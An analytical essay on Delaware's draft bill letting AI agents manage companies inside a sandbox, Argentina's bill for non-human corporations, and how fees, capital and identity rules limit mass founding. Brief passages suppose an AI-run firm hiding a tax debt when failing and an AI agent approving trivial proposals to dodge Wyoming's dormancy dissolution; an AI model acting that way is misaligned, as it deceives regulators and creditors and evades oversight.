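The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. Owners could form an AIC only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. As of 19 November nobody had introduced the bill, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The news site Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced next year. It would then need a three-fifths vote in each house because it creates a tax.

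For an owner who wants to launch fifty AI-run firms, the main limits would be these:

| Limit in the draft | What the owner would face |
|---|---|
| One application per innovation | Up to fifty applications, each with a testing plan, a wind-down plan and proof of capital |
| Application fee | A fee each time, set to cover the state's costs. The draft gives no amount |
| Committee approval | Six votes out of ten, normally within 30 days, with no appeal to a court |
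| Single member | One owner per AIC |
| Minimum capital | Cash in every AIC, in an amount the Secretary of State chooses |
| 24-month test | Each trial ends within two years |
| No AIC as member of an AIC | The first firm can't directly own the second |
| Annual tax | $1,000 per AIC, due in full before it can close |

Copies of a firm might not qualify. The draft defines an innovation as using an AI agent to do business "in a novel manner," and a second bookkeeping firm built from the same template is hardly novel. The committee could interpret "novel" broadly, but each approval authorizes only one AIC, so fifty copies would still need fifty approvals.

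The draft also requires applicants to be entities organized under Delaware law, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals, so a person would have to form an ordinary company before applying. An AIC may test its innovation only with a "counterparty," which must be an entity too. A bookkeeping AIC could therefore serve a restaurant that is a company but not a self-employed plumber, and a shop like Andon Market, whose customers are members of the public, apparently couldn't take part.

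The capital rule can require an owner to put in more than the minimum. An AIC must always hold cash equal to the minimum, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. If they don't, the owner has to add money, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $10,000, and an AIC with only $10,000 in the bank owes its customers $25,000 in refunds. The owner of an ordinary LLC would generally lose only the $10,000, but the draft, read literally, makes the AIC's owner pay in another $25,000.

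Another clause protects owners from an AIC's debts. The draft's main author, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC works like any limited liability company. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. If it adopted the literal reading, owners could no longer found hopeless firms and leave creditors with the unpaid debts.

The draft also deals with firms that won't close. Applicants must swear that they can terminate the AI agent, and must plan for winding down if the trial ends on schedule, if they quit early or if the state removes them. An AIC dissolves when its operating agreement calls for it, when its owner decides, when it has no owner, or when a court orders it. But the draft protects only the last two grounds from changes in the agreement, so a template's standard agreement could apparently take away the owner's power to dissolve the company.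 The owner could still switch the agent off, and a creditor or the state could ask a court to dissolve the AIC after 30 days without an agent.

The 24-month limit applies only to the test. When the test ends, the AIC has to stop offering its product, but the end of the test isn't a ground for dissolution, so the owner could keep an empty AIC on the register for $1,000 a year. The act would expire 36 months after passage, and it has no rule for AICs that still exist then.

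### One AI company owning another

The draft's entire rule on this subject is "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC." This prevents an AI-run company from founding another as its direct owner, and rules out the simplest version of Bayern's arrangement in which two companies own each other.

The draft doesn't cover indirect ownership. An ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member of an AIC, and nothing in the draft prevents an AIC from owning that LLC, so one AIC could set up an LLC that then applies to form a second AIC. The committee might refuse, but the application form doesn't have to include a question about who owns the applicant. The committee can and should add one.

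An AIC could also own any number of ordinary LLCs, if this fits the purpose stated in its founding certificate. Those LLCs would need the committee's approval only to have AICs of their own.

Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move AICs from the sandbox into permanent state law if the trial goes well. Delaware would then have a financial reason to relax the limits. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. If 100,000 AICs paid $1,000 each, they would increase that income by $100 million, or about 5 percent. A committee that could handle 20 applications a month would admit at most 600 companies over the sandbox's 30 months.

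### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to replace the country's 1972 company law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes the plan President Javier Milei set out in the Financial Times on 4 June. He wanted a "non-human corporation," run by AI agents or robots, that could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any.

Even the most autonomous form of company in Argentina's bill, modeled on a DAO, would need a human legal representative and a human promoter to sign the founding document, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The promoter would have unlimited liability for obligations taken on during formation, but only until the company was registered. A company subject to anti-money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer.

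The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable person creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. An AI can't go to prison, so the threat of prison wouldn't restrain it as it does human executives. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

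Milei answered in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier, people need a legal entity even more, because it gives them identifiable assets to claim against. He blamed the Dutch company's abuses on the state, which had given it an army and the right to make treaties. He also thought Harari had contradicted himself by writing that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. Milei took this as a reason to expect AI-run firms to obey the law more carefully than people do.

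Harari's two points are compatible, however. A firm that fears only closure will obey the law as long as breaking it is more likely to get the firm closed. Such a firm would therefore obey the law when healthy but cheat when failing. For example, if a firm will run out of money next month unless it hides a tax debt, it is certain to close if it obeys the law, but if it hides the debt, it closes only if somebody finds out.

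Milei's argument about assets is stronger, but a claim against a company is worth something only if the company has money. Delaware's draft addresses this by making part of the owner's protection depend on whether the AIC is adequately capitalized.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. The session ended without a committee report, amid doubts about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee took the bill up again on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*).

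Eight days later the government backed down. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) quotes Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promising that somebody would have to be responsible for every automated company. The final wording was not settled, and the bill was still in committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). iProfesional expected no vote by the full Senate before the second week of September.

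The responsible party could be a company, although some coverage presented the change as a demand for human control. Bullrich spoke of a management body with at least one legal person capable of supervising the software. Responsibility could then lead back to a chain of companies. The Argentine law firm Marval notes in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* that the bill also lets single-member companies own other single-member companies, the kind of link Delaware would forbid between two AICs. Neither newspaper mentions a limit on how many automated companies one responsible person could serve. Without such a limit, the new rule would add little to the cost of the three-hundredth company.

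A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines registration within 24 hours with human responsibility and identification of a company's true owners. This is probably the more useful approach for a country that wants fast founding, because it saves honest founders time without hiding who they are.

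### Knowing who is behind a company

Britain's identity checks apply to directors and the people who control a company. Each person verifies once and receives a personal code to use for every company they are involved in. Directors already in office when the checks began in November 2025 had to give their codes with the company's next annual confirmation statement, so the rule should now cover almost every company that files on time.

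British law doesn't limit how many companies a verified person can run. But verification codes let Companies House count each person's companies, which it could only guess at with an anonymous register. It could see, for example, that one person had founded 300 companies in a week.

The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act would have required most small companies to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes office issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they didn't have to name American owners. Bayern's ownerless LLC would have had trouble complying with the original rule, because it would have had to name a person on the form.

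The European Union is considering an optional EU-wide company form called EU Inc. Founders would do everything online, and national law could require them to appear in person only if their identity or legal capacity was in doubt, according to the Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026). This would keep founding quick for most people, but the arrangement depends on the software detecting doubtful identities.

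Quinn notes that several American states recognize businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as an LLC and be managed by software. As passed, the law also dissolved any DAO that had approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. Such a rule could dissolve the many DAOs that go silent without closing, but an AI agent could avoid dissolution by approving one trivial proposal every eleven months.

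A 2024 Wyoming law created a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. That minimum is a serious obstacle for a lone founder, unless the founder controls 100 blockchain accounts that count as members.

### Which foundings each rule would stop

The ordinary rules make different things expensive, so they stop different founders.

| Rule | What it makes expensive | Mainly stops | Hardly affects |
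|---|---|---|---|
| Founding fee | Each launch | Mass launches of long shots | A firm meant to last |
| Minimum capital | Each firm open at the same time | Hundreds of copies at once, and founders without savings | One short-lived firm after another |
| Identity check | Each new founder | Anonymous founders, and software with nobody behind it | One verified person with many firms |
| Annual charge | Each year on the register | Idle companies | Firms that close before the first payment |

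Company fees cost more per year for owners who replace their companies often. An owner who replaces a British company every six weeks pays £113 almost nine times a year, or about £980, while one who keeps the same company for ten years pays about £61 a year. An AIC would owe Delaware's $1,000 tax even if it closed after six weeks, so replacing one that often would cost about $8,700 a year in tax alone. If a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, as in the earlier example of mass founding, each success would have to be worth more than $1 million to cover the tax.

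But a high founding fee also affects existing firms. An owner who would have to pay it again to start a replacement has a reason to keep a weak firm open. Annual charges have the opposite effect because they make it costly to leave a firm idle, though Britain's £50 is too low to do much. Governments that worry about firms that merely keep themselves going should charge more for staying registered and less for starting.

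Minimum capital isn't spent, so an owner can reuse it for another firm. With a $10,000 minimum, 300 firms open at once would tie up $3 million, but 300 opened one after another might need only $10,000. Reuse would be slow, though. Under Delaware's draft, an owner who wants to cut off late claims from known creditors has to allow them at least 120 days, so each $10,000 could support a six-week firm only about twice a year. Capital rules also keep out capable people with no savings, as the old Chinese minimum seems to have done.

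An identity check could stop mass founding if the law also capped the number of companies per person. Owners would probably pay other people to register companies for them. With a cap of ten companies each, 300 companies would need 30 people, which would cost $1,500 at a hypothetical price of $50 a person. These people would charge more if directors were personally liable for what their companies did, so a cap would work much better with that liability.

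### Going elsewhere, or going without

Company law may do little to limit founding if founders can register wherever the rules are loosest. American courts generally decide questions such as who may manage a company under the law of the place where it was formed, even if all its customers live elsewhere. Governments are already competing to attract AI companies. The Next Web reports that Milei's government wants Argentina to become the first choice for AI ventures. In April the investor Mark Cuban wrote that some American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and digital currency, and Delaware's governor replied, "On it!"

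Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use the same objection to support their proposal, arguing that if the United States doesn't offer autonomous businesses a legal home, the businesses will move offshore, out of reach of any court. But the objection also counts against the strictness of Delaware's draft. If Nay is right that ordinary LLC laws don't clearly stop an AI agent from running a company, an owner can skip the committee, form an LLC in Wyoming and hand it to an agent the same day. In return for following its rules, the sandbox offers exemptions from some state rules and clearer protection from liability, which will appeal mainly to careful owners.

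Registering a company abroad has limited benefit for a founder, because the company still needs a bank or payment service that will accept it, and the consumer laws and licensing rules of the customer's country usually still apply. The American ownership-reporting rule now favors domestic companies, which are exempt, while foreign companies that register to do business in a state may have to report their owners. Most online sellers abroad would never register in a state, though, so the rule would affect few of them.

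Founders can also do without a company, as the people who launched millions of tokens on Pump.fun did. This is risky for an owner with assets. If fifty AI-run firms each have a 2 percent chance a year of causing $100,000 of harm, their owner faces an average of one such claim a year, and without a company, the owner's house and savings are at risk. An anonymous, untraceable founder avoids this risk. Company law therefore has the least influence over the people most likely to abuse cheap founding, and payment services, marketplaces and the police have to deal with them.

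An easier way for an honest owner to avoid the fees is to run 300 shops under different names inside one company. In Britain that would save nearly £34,000 in opening and closing fees. It would also pool the shops' debts, so a customer cheated by one could claim against the money earned by the other 299. Customers might well be safer than with 300 separate companies, but a business register would record only one founding even though the market had gained 300 new competitors.
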